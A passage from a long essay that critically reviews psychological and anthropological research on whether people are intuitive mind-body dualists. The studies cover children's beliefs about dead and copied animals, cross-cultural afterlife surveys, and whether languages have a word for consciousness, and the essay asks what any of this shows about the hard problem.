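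A reviewer of Berent's paper also suggested a simpler explanation, that seeing colour for the first time is a bigger change than taking a crash course. Berent replies that Mary's experience still seemed transformative in the experiments that did not compare it with learning. But those experiments compared a rose that Mary could see with one she did not notice, so they also compared a big event with a very small one.

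### Do questions about the brain test the hard problem?

Berent's central finding is that people expect Mary's experience to show up in her brain. She takes this to contradict the ontological account, but someone who finds experience deeply mysterious should expect the same. Even property dualists mostly believe that experiences go with particular brain activity. A brain scan would detect that activity whether it is the experience, causes it or accompanies it. Berent acknowledges that her test relies on assumptions that go beyond Chalmers's claims, including that people who share his view would be impressed by Mary's experience because it *seems* non-physical.

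The ratings from before and after Mary left the room are also hard to compare. Berent asked people to judge how much Mary's scientific knowledge would show up in her brain by comparing her scan with that of a twin who knew nothing about colour. They judged how much seeing red would show up by comparing Mary's own scans from before and after she saw it. People may expect a change within one brain to be easier or harder to spot than a difference between two brains, whatever they think about knowledge and experience.

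The word "transformative" is also a problem, because losing a parent or learning to swim can transform someone without revealing a fact that physics leaves out. Jackson's argument depends on whether Mary learns something she could not have worked out from everything she already knew. Many physicalists who deny that she learns a new fact would agree that seeing red changed her life. Asking laypeople whether Mary could have worked out, before leaving the room, what red looks like would have come much closer to testing for a hard-problem intuition.

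If Berent is right about which mental states seem physical, her explanation is also incomplete. Hard-problem intuitions are mainly about pains, colours and other felt states, which her participants connected most closely with the body. The intuitive dualism she describes would make knowledge, rather than feelings, seem non-physical. It might explain why some people think their memories could go to heaven, but not obviously why anyone thinks science cannot account for the look of a rose.

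Berent brought zombies into the argument in 2024, in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”*. She argues that zombies seem possible because intuitive dualism makes it easy to imagine a body without a mind, and she explains swapped colours the same way. She concedes that these cases alone can't settle the question, because people might find zombies conceivable either through bias or because consciousness really is non-physical. She therefore compares zombies with Mary. According to her reasoning in Northeastern University's *Our brains trick us into thinking consciousness can reside outside the body*, people treat consciousness as non-physical when they imagine a zombie twin, but as physical when they expect Mary's experience to show up in her brain. Consciousness itself can't have changed between the two stories, so Berent concludes that people's intuitions about it are untrustworthy.

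But the two answers are compatible, because someone can imagine a body without experience and still expect experience and brain activity to occur together in every real person. To show that people changed their minds, Berent would need them to accept in one story that an experience is nothing more than brain activity and deny it in the other. Even then, she would need to check whether the word "zombie" affected the answers, since the participants who imagined a body without thoughts or feelings were thinking of a "zombie" twin.

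## Are children natural mind-body dualists?

Berent's explanations of Mary and zombies depend on the claim that people are intuitive dualists from early in life. The best-known argument for this claim is in the psychologist Paul Bloom's 2004 book *Descartes' Baby*. Bloom proposed that humans have evolved one way of thinking about objects and another way of thinking about people, and therefore see bodies and souls as different things. He wrote that "we are natural Cartesians", after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that a person is an immaterial mind that uses a physical body.

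Claiming that children are natural dualists goes further than claiming they can tell a person from a toy. Hodge (2008) points out in *Descartes' Mistake* that dualism is intuitive only if people think of minds as non-physical by default, without reflecting. Being able to follow a story about a ghost doesn't show that someone thinks this way, just as being able to say what a unicorn would eat doesn't show that someone believes in unicorns.

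### Two systems and a moving hand

Babies expect objects to be solid, to hold together and to move only when something touches them. If one ball rolls into another and the second starts moving only after a delay, even newborns react with surprise. Psychologists call this understanding intuitive physics. They use "theory of mind" for the ability to explain what people do by what they want and believe. For example, an observer who sees someone reach for a water bottle assumes that the person thinks there is water in it.

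Berent (2023), in *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, argues that intuitive physics and theory of mind conflict. According to intuitive physics, a hand is a solid object that should stay still until something pushes it, but according to theory of mind, a belief can move it. Berent suggests that people may resolve the conflict by assuming that beliefs aren't physical.

That last step is the weakest, because children could also resolve the conflict by deciding that people and animals are objects that move themselves. They would then not need to believe in an immaterial mind.

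Berent has tested the theory on adults. If theory of mind helps to produce dualism, people who are worse at it should be less dualist. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) describes a comparison with autistic people, who often find it harder to read others' minds. The autistic participants were more likely than the others to say that a person's thoughts would appear in a replica of the body, and only the non-autistic participants expected thoughts to survive death.

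Berent then compared men and women, because men tend to score slightly lower on tests of theory of mind. She asked 240 people online about 80 psychological traits. Men were more likely than women to expect knowledge and beliefs to appear in a replica of someone's body, and less likely to expect traits of any kind to persist in an afterlife. Across the sample, people who scored higher on a theory-of-mind test tended to give more dualist answers (a correlation of .24).

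A correlation of that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers. The groups may also differ in how religious they are, which would affect their answers about an afterlife. Even a strong correlation among adults would not show whether the conflict between the two systems makes small children dualists.

### What does a dead mouse keep?

In 2004 Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund published the study that Bloom treats as his main evidence. They put on a puppet show in which an alligator eats a baby mouse and then asked whether the dead mouse still had various needs, thoughts and feelings.

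Most children, including 4- to 6-year-olds, understood that the mouse's body had stopped working, though 6- to 8-year-olds said so more consistently. In a second experiment, with children aged 4 to 12, the youngest were equally likely to say that thoughts and bodily feelings such as hunger continued after death, while the oldest were more likely to say this of thoughts than of bodily feelings. A third experiment included adults and a wider range of mental states. Older children and adults often said the dead mouse still had knowledge and emotions, but preschoolers made few distinctions among psychological states.

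According to a 2007 post on the blog A Guy in the Pew, only 40% of adults said the dead mouse no longer believed he was smarter than his brother. On questions about knowledge and belief, adults did not differ significantly from kindergartners.

Bering and Bjorklund argue that children do not simply learn to believe in an afterlife. If they did, older children should credit the dead with more mental states than younger children do, but they credit them with fewer. In *Reading the Minds of the Dead* (University of Arkansas), Bering attributes the remaining beliefs about the dead's mental states to how people imagine death. He says people put themselves in the dead person's place. They can imagine no longer being tired or sensing anything, because these states come and go in ordinary life, but they find it much harder to imagine having no thoughts or emotions.

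This explanation is plausible, but it does not depend on dualism, because someone can fail to imagine an absence of thought without believing that thought can exist outside a body.

The age trend also looks different if the question is about dualism rather than the afterlife. Belief that the dead have mental states falls with age, as Bering and Bjorklund say, but older children distinguish more between mental and bodily states, as a dualist must. A 4-year-old who says that the dead mouse is still hungry and still loves his mother may just not understand death. An 11-year-old who says that the mouse is no longer hungry but still loves his mother is treating the mind differently from the body, though she has also had several more years to hear about heaven.

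The word "still" may also have affected the answers. Saying that the mouse does not still love his mother can sound as if he has stopped caring about her, and some people may have said yes to avoid implying that.

### Does a copied hamster remember?

Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012), in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, avoided the subject of death. They showed 5- and 6-year-olds a live hamster and a machine that seemed to make an exact copy of it. Hood explains in a HuffPost article that they based the technique on *The Prestige*, a film about rival magicians, because young children are not good at thought experiments.

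The children then judged which of the first hamster's features the second one had. Scientific American gives a broken tooth as an example of a physical feature, and the memories were of things that had happened between the hamster and the child. Children thought the copy had more of the physical features than of the memories. A second study compared the hamster's memories with events recorded by a digital camera, and children thought the machine was less likely to copy the memories than the recorded events. So they did not think that machines are simply unable to copy a record of the past.

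Hood and colleagues conclude that the results fit the view that young children regard "some mental properties" as distinct from physical ones. Even this cautious conclusion may be too strong, because a child could reason that the second hamster has only just appeared, so it can't remember meeting her. Many adults who think memories are entirely physical would agree that nobody can remember an event that happened to someone else.

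Children may also not know that memories depend on the brain. Corriveau, Pasquini and Harris (2005) proposed that children hear adults mention the mind more than the brain when talking about deciding, remembering, thinking and dreaming, and that they pick up this way of talking. A child who has never heard that brains store memories has no reason to expect a copied body to contain them. Not thinking of memory as physical is different from thinking that it is non-physical, and the hamster study cannot distinguish between the two.

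When researchers have asked children directly what the brain does, the answers have not sharply separated the mind from the brain. Hodge describes a study by Rebekah Richert and Paul Harris in which children said that the mind and the brain do similar jobs, but that the soul does different ones, such as keeping a person alive, guiding moral choices and connecting with God. This is a problem for Bloom, who treats mind and soul as the same thing. If children separate anything from the body, it may be the soul they have heard about in religious settings rather than the mind that feels and thinks.

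### Do children start with bodies?

The psychologists Michael Barlev and Andrew Shtulman argued in 2021 that Bloom has the order of events backwards. In their view, children start out thinking of minds as embodied, and some learn about disembodied minds from their culture. The two accounts predict opposite changes with age:

| Account | Youngest children | As they grow older |
|---|---|---|
| Separating mind from body is innate | Treat minds as separable from bodies | Connect the two more closely as they learn about people |
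| Separating mind from body is learned | Treat minds as tied to bodies | Separate the two more, if their culture does |

Shtulman (2022), in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, draws much of the evidence for the second account from children's ideas about God. If children naturally thought of minds without bodies, they should find it easy to think of God as one. But young children are as likely to say that God eats, grows and stretches as that God thinks, dreams and talks. They also attribute more human properties to God than their parents do. When asked to draw God, children usually draw an ordinary man, while adolescents draw something symbolic, such as a cross or a beam of light.

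The drawings are weak evidence, since it is hard to draw a mind with no body and most children have seen pictures of God as a man. The finding that children think God eats and grows is much better evidence, because a child could easily have said no.

The bodily idea of God seems to last into adulthood. In *The Embodied God* (2019), Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues found that Christian believers were slower and less accurate at judging statements in which God has no body. Shtulman gives the example that believers find it harder to accept that God occupies the space inside a boulder than the space inside a church. If people thought of minds as disembodied by default, they should have no difficulty with the boulder.

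Research on death is more divided. Shtulman reports that children initially think psychological properties end at death along with bodily ones, and that they learn otherwise if their culture believes in an afterlife. Barrett and Behne (2005), in *Children's understanding of death as the cessation of agency*, found that by age 4, children in Germany and Shuar children in Ecuador deny that the dead can act. This is hard to reconcile with the mouse study, in which the youngest children were the most likely to say that some of the mouse's abilities continued after death.

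Part of the explanation may be that children have more than one way of thinking about death. Paul Harris and Marta Giménez told children about the death of a grandparent, with either a doctor or a priest breaking the news. Hodge reports that 11-year-olds who heard about the priest were more likely to say that the grandparent's mental processes continued, and also that the bodily ones did. The answers for mental and bodily processes differed by only about one question in six. The religious story made these children believe in a fuller afterlife, but not an especially disembodied one.

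Hodge makes the same point about adults, who bury their dead with food and valuables and expect to recognise their relatives in heaven. He also accuses Bloom of contradicting himself. Bloom says that dualism is natural but that ghosts are memorable because they violate common sense. This criticism is less convincing, because people could easily think of a mind apart from its body and still be startled by the idea of meeting one.

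Some evidence does suggest that young children separate minds from bodies. Chudek and colleagues (2014) showed 180 Canadian children aged 2 to 10 ambiguous cartoons in which a named character might or might not have moved into another body. This method does not require children to know anything about death, God or brains. Berent and Sansiveri (2025) cite the study as evidence of such a separation in *Are You a Closet Dualist?* The study supports the idea that children can follow a person from one body to another, but it does not show that they think of the person as immaterial.

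In *Davinci the Dualist*, Berent accepts that dualist beliefs differ between cultures and change as children develop, but she doubts that learning alone can produce them, partly because they are so widespread. Her theory also allows for children who think God has a body. In *How to tell a dualist?*, she describes dualism as a "soft" bias that other biases can outweigh, just as someone who wants cheap coffee may still buy an expensive cup because it tastes better. The competing bias is essentialism, which ties a person's nature to the body.

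Two opposing biases, dualism and essentialism, could well explain why people picture hungry ghosts, but they could also explain almost any other result. If children separate mind from body, the result can be attributed to dualism, and if they don't, it can be attributed to essentialism. To make the theory testable, Berent needs to measure the strength of each bias separately and predict which will be stronger before the children answer.

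In their own experiments, published in 2025, Berent and Sansiveri looked for dualism that people don't notice in themselves. University students had to decide quickly whether words such as "hand" or "knowledge" belonged under a pair of headings. They were faster and more accurate with body words when the other heading was "object" than when it was "stuff", which included water and sand. For mind words, the pairing made no difference. In later experiments, "airy" helped people classify mind words more than "solid" did, even among participants who explicitly rejected dualism.

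Berent and Sansiveri conclude that people tacitly think of the mind as ethereal. A simpler possibility is that people don't associate any abstract noun, including "knowledge", with solid things. Running the same test with words such as "Tuesday" or "justice" would help settle this. The experiments also don't help resolve the dispute about children, and Berent and Sansiveri say they did not set out to test where dualism comes from.

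The studies of children support Barlev and Shtulman more than Bloom's strongest claim. Young children do not seem to think of minds as bodiless by default, and older children and adults separate mind from body most sharply. A weaker version of Bloom's view, that children easily learn to separate the two, could still be true.

### From ghosts to toothaches

Even if Bloom were right, getting from dualism to the hard problem would take a further step. Berent makes this step quickly in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”*, reasoning that consciousness is a mental state and minds seem ethereal, so by default consciousness should seem non-physical.

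This would work if people thought all mental states were equally separate from the body. Berent's work on Mary already suggested that they don't, and the studies of children and other adults add to the mismatch between the states that seem least bodily and the ones that puzzle philosophers:

| Mental state | How bodily it seems | Central to the hard problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and belief | Older children and adults often let a dead mouse keep them; adults doubt that a copied body would have them | No |
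| Memories of events | 5- and 6-year-olds expect a copied hamster to have fewer of these than physical features | Not usually |
| Emotions | Older children and adults often let a dead mouse keep them; Berent's adults link them to the body | Partly |
| Seeing colours | Adults link this to the eyes | Yes |
| Pain | Adults treat it as a bodily sensation | Yes |

Pain is the clearest mismatch. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, Weisman, King and Humphreys (2025) found that US adults group pain with hunger when they think about young children's minds, and put love and planning in other groups. Shtulman reports that few Jewish or Christian adults think God feels pain or senses warmth, though they readily attribute other psychological properties to God. People apparently think that a mind without a body can know things but can't feel pain.

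Philosophers tend to rank the difficulties the other way round, counting memory among the easy problems and why a toothache hurts as the hard one. A child who thinks a dead mouse still loves its mother may therefore find nothing especially puzzling about sensation.

Berent is aware of the mismatch and argues that her account of Mary also explains why philosophers choose colours and other perceptions as their main examples. Even if she is right, her account does not explain why these examples seem puzzling.

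One recent finding, however, suggests the kind of link between dualism and felt experience that Berent's argument depends on. *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain* found that adults were more likely to attribute a psychological phenomenon to the soul, and less likely to attribute it to the brain, if it involved a strong first-person experience. For phenomena such as falling in love, quick judgments leaned towards the soul and slower ones towards the brain, but speed made no such difference for phenomena such as reading a map.

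Still, falling in love is an unusual example. English speakers talk of loving someone "with all my heart and soul", and Hodge notes that they connect the soul with love and morality more generally. They do not mention the soul when they describe stubbing a toe. To support a link with the hard problem, the pattern would have to hold for sensations such as itches, burns and the taste of salt.

However, the mismatch does not prove that children lack problem intuitions. "Bodily" in everyday speech does not mean "explained by physics". A boy who is sure that the pain is in his knee may still not see why a scraped knee hurts and a scraped table doesn't. He would have the beginnings of an explanatory-gap intuition without believing in souls, and a study of his beliefs about ghosts or dead mice would not detect it.

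Hood and colleagues' machine would be a good way to look for such an intuition. After the machine appears to copy the hamster, a researcher could ask a child whether the copy would feel anything if someone pinched it. A child who said it would squeak but feel nothing would be describing something like a philosophical zombie. A child who said it would feel the pinch but not remember her would be treating memory, but not pain, as separate from the body.

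## Do people in different cultures divide mind from body in the same way?

Most of the children in the mouse, hamster and God studies grew up in Western countries, where people have talked about souls for centuries. If these children separate minds from bodies, they may have learned it from the adults around them. Bloom's claim that people are natural dualists therefore needs evidence from places with other religions and other ways of talking about people.

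### Do beetles feel love?

In 2021 Kara Weisman and her colleagues published a study of 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They asked questions about humans, animals and other things, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. According to Inverse, they also asked whether ghosts get hungry. The Stanford anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann led the collaboration between anthropologists and psychologists that produced the study, according to UMass Amherst.

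The researchers tried to work out people's categories from their answers, without asking anyone to define the mind. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that tend to go together. To take an invented example, suppose someone answers four questions about four beings:

| Being | Gets hungry? | Feels pain? | Remembers things? | Makes choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
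| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beetle | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ghost | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rock | No | No | No | No |

This person always gives the same answer about hunger as about pain, and the same answer about remembering as about choosing. But their answers about hunger don't predict their answers about remembering. They say that one of the two beings that get hungry remembers things, and so does one of the two that don't. Factor analysis would put hunger and pain in one group and remembering and choosing in another. Real answers are much less tidy, so researchers have to judge how many groups the correlations support and what to call them.

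Among both adults and children in all five countries, cognitive abilities such as remembering formed a separate group from bodily sensations such as hunger. Some groups of participants treated love and other social emotions as part of the body, some treated them as part of the mind, and for others they formed a third category. Weisman and her colleagues conclude that a distinction between mind and body is common across diverse cultures and present by middle childhood.

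The five countries differ enough in religion and language to make the agreement impressive. However, these maps depend on which beings are on the list. Without the ghost, hunger and memory in the invented example would correlate at 0.5 instead of zero. Beliefs about particular beings can also move a capacity from one group to another. If people in one country think that ghosts love their living relatives, love will tend to be grouped with memory there, even if people everywhere have the same idea of what love is.

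People can also group capacities without thinking that some of them are non-physical. If people rated household appliances, they would probably group heating with boiling and playing music with telling the time, but they would not think that radios are non-physical. Cohen, Burdett and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences*, came closer to the question by studying how far people think various capacities depend on the body. They found that people in the United Kingdom and on Marajó Island, in the Brazilian Amazon, sorted the capacities in similar ways. But someone can think that memory depends less on the body than hunger does and still believe that memory needs a brain.

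The recurring division may even be evidence against a universal everyday category of experience. Pain is a bodily sensation, but in Weisman's earlier American study people grouped seeing with remembering and choosing. People everywhere may therefore put pain and seeing in different groups.

However, how people group mental abilities may depend on the question they are asked. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow* describes a study in which people in six countries judged when mental abilities develop. They thought perceptual abilities emerge early and reflective and evaluative ones later, which separates seeing from thinking. One of the researchers, Meng, cautions that the team does not know whether this view of the mind is universal.

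### Did Penny change bodies?

In *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism*, a draft of a paper they published in 2018, Chudek, McNamara and colleagues (2013) set out to test whether people learn dualism from Western culture. Canadian children at a science museum in Vancouver watched the cartoons in which a character might have moved into another body. The researchers showed the same cartoons to 42 children and 38 adults from two villages on Yasawa, a remote Fijian island with no reliable electricity.

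The main character is Penny, a pentagon who likes cake. In the crucial scene, a wall separates her from a cake, and the gap in it is too small for her. She gives up and stops moving. A moment later a small triangle comes to life, goes through the gap and reaches the cake. The researchers then asked participants to point to Penny, and counted anyone who pointed to the triangle as having seen her change bodies. In some versions the pentagon moves close to the triangle before stopping, and in some its eyes disappear and reappear on the triangle.

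| What happened to the pentagon | Canadian children who chose the triangle | Fijian children | Fijian adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moved away | 10% | Not tested | Not tested |
| It moved away and its eyes passed to the triangle | 47% | Not tested | Not tested |
| It moved close | 23% | 55% | 44% |
| It moved close and its bow tie passed to the triangle | 30% | Not tested | Not tested |
| It moved close and its eyes passed to the triangle | 72% | 70% | 55% |

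In an earlier scene with no hint of a change, only 4.4% of participants pointed to the wrong thing. Chudek and colleagues reasoned that if people learn dualism from Western culture, Canadians should see more changes of body than Fijians, as should Fijians with more Western-style schooling than those with less. Instead, Fijians were more likely than Canadians to choose the triangle, which meant seeing a change of body, and each extra year of schooling reduced a Fijian's odds of choosing it by about 20%. Age made no significant difference. They conclude that dualist thinking develops early and needs little cultural input.

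The results are good evidence that people don't need Descartes, or a Western education, to imagine someone changing bodies. They are weaker evidence that culture plays little part, because Fijians have local sources for the same idea in Yasawan villagers' ordinary concern with spirits and witchcraft. The Canadian children were also younger, about five on average compared with about nine for the Fijian children, and the researchers tested no Canadian adults. They adjusted for age statistically, but could not tell whether Canadians become more dualist as they grow up.

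It is also unclear what the Fijians were following. The researchers used the eyes to show that people were tracking a mind, but in Fiji the eyes made no significant difference. With only about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Some participants may have taken "Penny" to mean whichever shape was going after the cake. Chudek and colleagues reply that this would not explain why Canadian children responded so much more to eyes than to a bow tie. That is a fair reply for Canada, but eyes are part of the body, so a child who saw Penny's eyes on the triangle might have concluded that some of Penny's body was there too.

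### In how many countries does a dead grandmother still love her grandson?

Studies of beliefs about death test more directly whether people separate mind from body, and they have found less dualism. *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2021) covered six populations with diverse beliefs, including non-Western societies. As in earlier research, participants were more likely to say that knowledge and desires continue after death than that perception and bodily states do. But in every population, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers, saying that a dead person's mental states had stopped.

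Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, found much the same with 10,195 adults in 24 countries. Participants read about Bill, whose grandmother has just died, and answered yes or no to six questions about her. These are the percentages who said that each state continued, in six of the countries and overall:

| Country | Being hungry | Having a working brain | Hearing Bill's voice | Knowing his favorite food | Wanting to talk to him | Loving him |
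|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | 27 | 34 | 50 | 63 | 82 |
| India | 28 | 42 | 52 | 65 | 59 | 73 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 43 | 50 | 52 | 69 |
| Morocco | 4 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 39 | 55 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 4 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 31 |
| Turkey | 2 | 7 | 17 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| All 24 countries | 5 | 11 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 59 |

In every country, participants thought that mental states were more likely to continue than bodily ones. Yet in 19 of the 24 countries, the most common response was that all six states had stopped. The exceptions were China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore. People could give anywhere from zero to six yes answers, so the most common response was not necessarily the majority response. Across the whole sample, 39% said that all six states had stopped and 61% said that at least one continued.

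Whether these people count as dualists depends on the standard. People in all 24 countries tended to treat the mind as more likely than the body to survive death, but in most countries they did not think by default that the mind survives. Bloom's claim is about how people think by default, so the second standard applies, and Barrett and colleagues are justified in rejecting universal intuitive dualism about the afterlife.

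Explicit religious teaching also seems to explain more than Bloom would expect. About 19% of Hoogeveen and colleagues' participants expressed some belief in life after death but said that all of the grandmother's states had stopped. Only about 6% rejected an afterlife but said that at least one of her mental or bodily states continued. If an intuition about minds came first and religion built on it, the second group should be larger. Pew Research Center's *Beliefs about the afterlife* (2025) also reports that stated belief in life after death varies widely by region and is most common in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa and least common in Europe.

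The story also may not measure dualism at all. Hoogeveen and colleagues had participants choose between pictures of two circles, representing mind and body, that overlapped to different degrees. People who chose more separate circles were no more likely to say that the grandmother's mental states outlasted her bodily ones. As in the mouse study, some may also have said yes to avoid sounding cruel. The researchers suggest testing this by asking whether anger and jealousy continue too.

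### A corpse and a tomb in Madagascar

Anthropologists who have lived with the people they interview can compare what those people say with what they do. Rita Astuti did long periods of fieldwork between 1987 and 2004 in Betania, a village of about 1,000 people on the west coast of Madagascar. The villagers are Vezo, who live by fishing and trading fish. They build tombs for their ancestors, tell them about journeys and new houses, and offer them food and rum when the ancestors seem angry. An anthropologist who saw only this would probably conclude that the Vezo believe minds survive death.

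Astuti and Harris (2008), in *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, show that people in different cultures divide mind from body in only partly the same way. They interviewed 56 children aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults. Half heard a story about Rampy, who falls ill and dies, and half heard one about Rapeto, whose many descendants build him a tomb. Everyone then answered 14 questions about the dead man: seven about his body, such as whether his heart beats, and seven about his mind, such as whether he knows his wife's name.

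| Story | Children who said that all 14 processes had stopped | Adults who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Illness and corpse | 46% | 35% |
| Descendants and tomb | 4% | 17% |

The two stories drew on different ways of thinking about death that the same people use at different times. When Vezo prepare a dead woman for burial, they wash her in cold water because she cannot feel it and pull hard at her tangled hair because she feels no pain. Soon afterwards they tell her children never to say her name again, in case she comes back. Astuti and Harris doubt that the Vezo feel any contradiction, since the Vezo rarely need both ways of thinking at once.

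Vezo adults were more likely than children to say that mental processes continue after death. On average, children said that 5.2 of the seven mental processes had stopped, and adults said 4.3. In a second study, 16 seven-year-olds said that most processes stop at death and made no distinction between mind and body, while 18 five-year-olds answered no better than chance. The five-year-olds may have been too shy to show what they knew, and the younger children did not hear the story about the tomb. Even so, the pattern supports Barlev and Shtulman's view that children learn to separate mind from body, because Vezo adults deal with the ancestors and children mostly do not.

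This conflicts with the results from Fiji less than it may seem to, because following a character into a new body is different from believing that a dead relative can still be angry. The first might develop early, while the second might depend on ritual.

Religious stories do not always make people think of the dead as minds without bodies, either. In *Does the Body Survive Death* (2017), Watson-Jones and colleagues compared people in Austin, Texas, with people on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, the religious version of the story made Americans more likely to say that both mental and biological processes continue after death, but in Vanuatu it mainly affected answers about biological processes.

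### How private is a mind?

People who agree that minds differ from bodies can still disagree about where the mind ends. Luhrmann (2021) writes in *Mind*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, that people in different cultures have different ideas about what thoughts can do and where the boundary between mind and world lies. Anthropologists call a mind "porous" if people believe that things can pass through this boundary. For example, people may believe that one person's envy can make a neighbor ill, or that a spirit can put a thought into someone's head. Many Americans, by contrast, think of the mind as a private place whose contents affect the world only when the person acts on them.

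These ideas go along with differences in what people report experiencing. According to UMass Amherst, an earlier study from the same project, published in February 2021, identified two factors that make people more likely to sense gods and spirits: thinking of the mind as porous and tending to become absorbed in one's own inner experience.

Porosity could matter for the hard problem because it affects how private the mind seems. Gottlieb and Lombrozo found that Americans were most doubtful about scientific explanations of mental states that seemed private. If those states seem beyond science because they seem private, people who think that spirits or neighbors can reach into a mind might feel the difficulty less. They might also reject a brain-based explanation for an unrelated reason, such as believing that a spirit sent the feeling. Counting that answer in a survey as a hard-problem intuition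 would confuse a rival explanation with an explanatory gap.

Luhrmann also observes that every ethnography describes people who think, feel and are aware. This is a good reason to expect people everywhere to talk about particular experiences, but it gives little evidence about whether they find those experiences mysterious.

### What can go wrong when a questionnaire travels

Translation affects the results even when researchers know the language well. Vezo has three relevant words. *Vata* roughly means "body". *Say* is something like intelligence and good sense, which children have little of, and *fanahy* is a person's character and identity, which most adults say wanders off during sleep. Astuti and Harris translate the last two as "mind" and "spirit". After their other questions, they asked whether each still worked in the dead man. Twelve adults said that his *say* had stopped but his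 *fanahy* had not, and three said the reverse. Researchers who translated "mind" as *fanahy* would have found the Vezo more dualist. Neither *say* nor *fanahy* means experience.

Participants also may not share the assumptions built into a question. Astuti and Harris asked whether the dead man dreams, but had to discard the answers because many children thought the question was whether people would see him in *their* dreams. In Hoogeveen and colleagues' religious version, a priest tells Bill that his grandmother is with God, and the questions begin "Now that she is with God", which implies that she still exists in some form. This wording made people 9.8% more likely to say that her states continued. The cartoons avoid most of these problems because participants only have to understand a name, but then the researchers have to guess why someone pointed to the triangle.

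Comparisons between countries are particularly risky. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that the six questions did not group together the same way in every country. Participants in most countries treated hearing as more like loving than like being hungry, but those in India and China did not. The same score can therefore mean different things in two countries. The samples also differed, with some made up of students and others of online panels. The Turkish participants were about as religious as the Chinese ones on the researchers' scale, which suggests they were not typical of Turkey. Everyone in the study had internet access, which excludes most people who live as the Vezo do.

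### Has anyone asked about the explanatory gap?

No published study seems to have asked people outside industrial societies about the explanatory gap. Sytsma and Ozdemir's cross-cultural version of the robot study was about which beings people think see red and feel pain. Research is reaching more places. Nelder and colleagues (2026) studied how children, adolescents and adults in 33 communities think about animals' thoughts and feelings, but this study is also about which beings have mental states.

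The existing results therefore don't give either side of the dispute enough evidence. The fact that people in many cultures distinguish hunger from memory does not show that people everywhere sense an explanatory gap. Equally, the Vezo who wash a corpse in cold water may still have no idea why living bodies feel anything.

Díaz's questions would be difficult to ask people who have never heard of neurons. The questions were about activity in one part of the brain, so these people would need a lesson before they could answer. They might then reject the statement that brain activity fully explains pain because they distrust the lesson, as some of Díaz's American participants seem to have done. A researcher could ask about a cut hand instead of the brain, but would still have to convey what *fully* explained means without suggesting that pain is a special case.

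## Do all languages have a word for consciousness?

Astuti and Harris translate two Vezo words as "mind" and "spirit", but neither word means experience. This is not unusual. Reuter cites a dictionary entry by the philosopher Étienne Balibar as evidence that many languages have no equivalent of "consciousness". If experience were too obvious to miss, Sytsma and Fischer would expect ordinary languages to have a word for it.

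The philosopher Kathy Wilkes built an argument on such missing words in a 1988 essay, translated into Slovenian as *—, yishi, duh, um in zavest*. The dash stands for the ancient Greek word for consciousness, because Wilkes thought there wasn't one. She conceded that a missing word proves nothing by itself, since every language lacks words that others have, and scientists need terms such as "electron" that ordinary speakers never had. But philosophers who put consciousness at the centre of psychology say that we all know we have it. For Wilkes, that makes it more like a tiger, a familiar thing, than an electron, so it is worth asking how whole cultures got by without the word.

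### Greek, Chinese, Croatian and French

Wilkes thought that ancient Greek had no word even roughly equivalent to "mind" or "consciousness". Translators often use "soul" for *psyche*, but every living thing had a psyche, including grass. Hacker explains in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness* that the Greek verb *sunoida*, like the Latin *conscio*, meant knowing something together with another person, or perhaps just knowing it well. Carpenter finds in *On Plato's lack of consciousness* that every Greek word that seems to capture some aspect of consciousness has its own distinct meaning.

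Greek writers managed well without a word for consciousness. Aristotle discussed sleep, dreams, pain, emotions and the five senses, and Wilkes took this as a sign that the word is dispensable. These discussions also suggest that Aristotle noticed many of the states that philosophers now call experiences, but they don't establish whether any Greek writer found those states hard to explain. According to *Problems with 'consciousness'*, only the context and arguments in the texts can show that.

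The nearest Chinese word to "consciousness" is *yishi*. Wilkes knew almost no Chinese and relied on native speakers, especially Qiu Renzong, who described three modern uses. In the first, *yishi* is the opposite of matter and includes judgment, will and personality, much of which English speakers would not call conscious. In the second, it is the highest level of mental development, which is inseparable from language and found only in humans, so a dog's pain would not count. In the third, it means being aware of something, which matches one English use of "conscious".

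Chinese Buddhists used the word *yishi* to translate a Sanskrit term for awareness of thoughts and other mental objects, as distinct from sights and sounds. In the nineteenth century, Japanese scholars chose the same two characters, pronounced *ishiki*, to translate the European word for consciousness, and the newer meaning then spread to China. So modern Chinese speakers' use of *yishi* in the philosophers' sense is not independent evidence that people everywhere form this concept. The Buddhist term is better evidence, since it shows that Chinese writers were classifying kinds of awareness many centuries earlier.

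Croatian, however, has a word, *svijest*, that easily translates "consciousness". "Mind" is harder to translate, because *um* sounds too intellectual and *duh* too spiritual. Of Wilkes's three foreign examples, only Greek lacks a word for consciousness altogether.

In French, *conscience* means both consciousness and moral conscience. Someone who faints loses *conscience*, and someone with a bad *conscience* feels guilty. French speakers still distinguish the two meanings, so people can have two concepts but only one word for them.

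Wilkes wanted psychologists to stop using the word "consciousness". She thought "conscious" lumps together being awake, having bodily sensations, perceiving with the senses and thinking, and she doubted that anything important unites pains with thoughts about mathematics. She may be right about that, but on Chalmers's view, being puzzled by pain is enough to raise the hard problem.

### Sixty-five shared meanings

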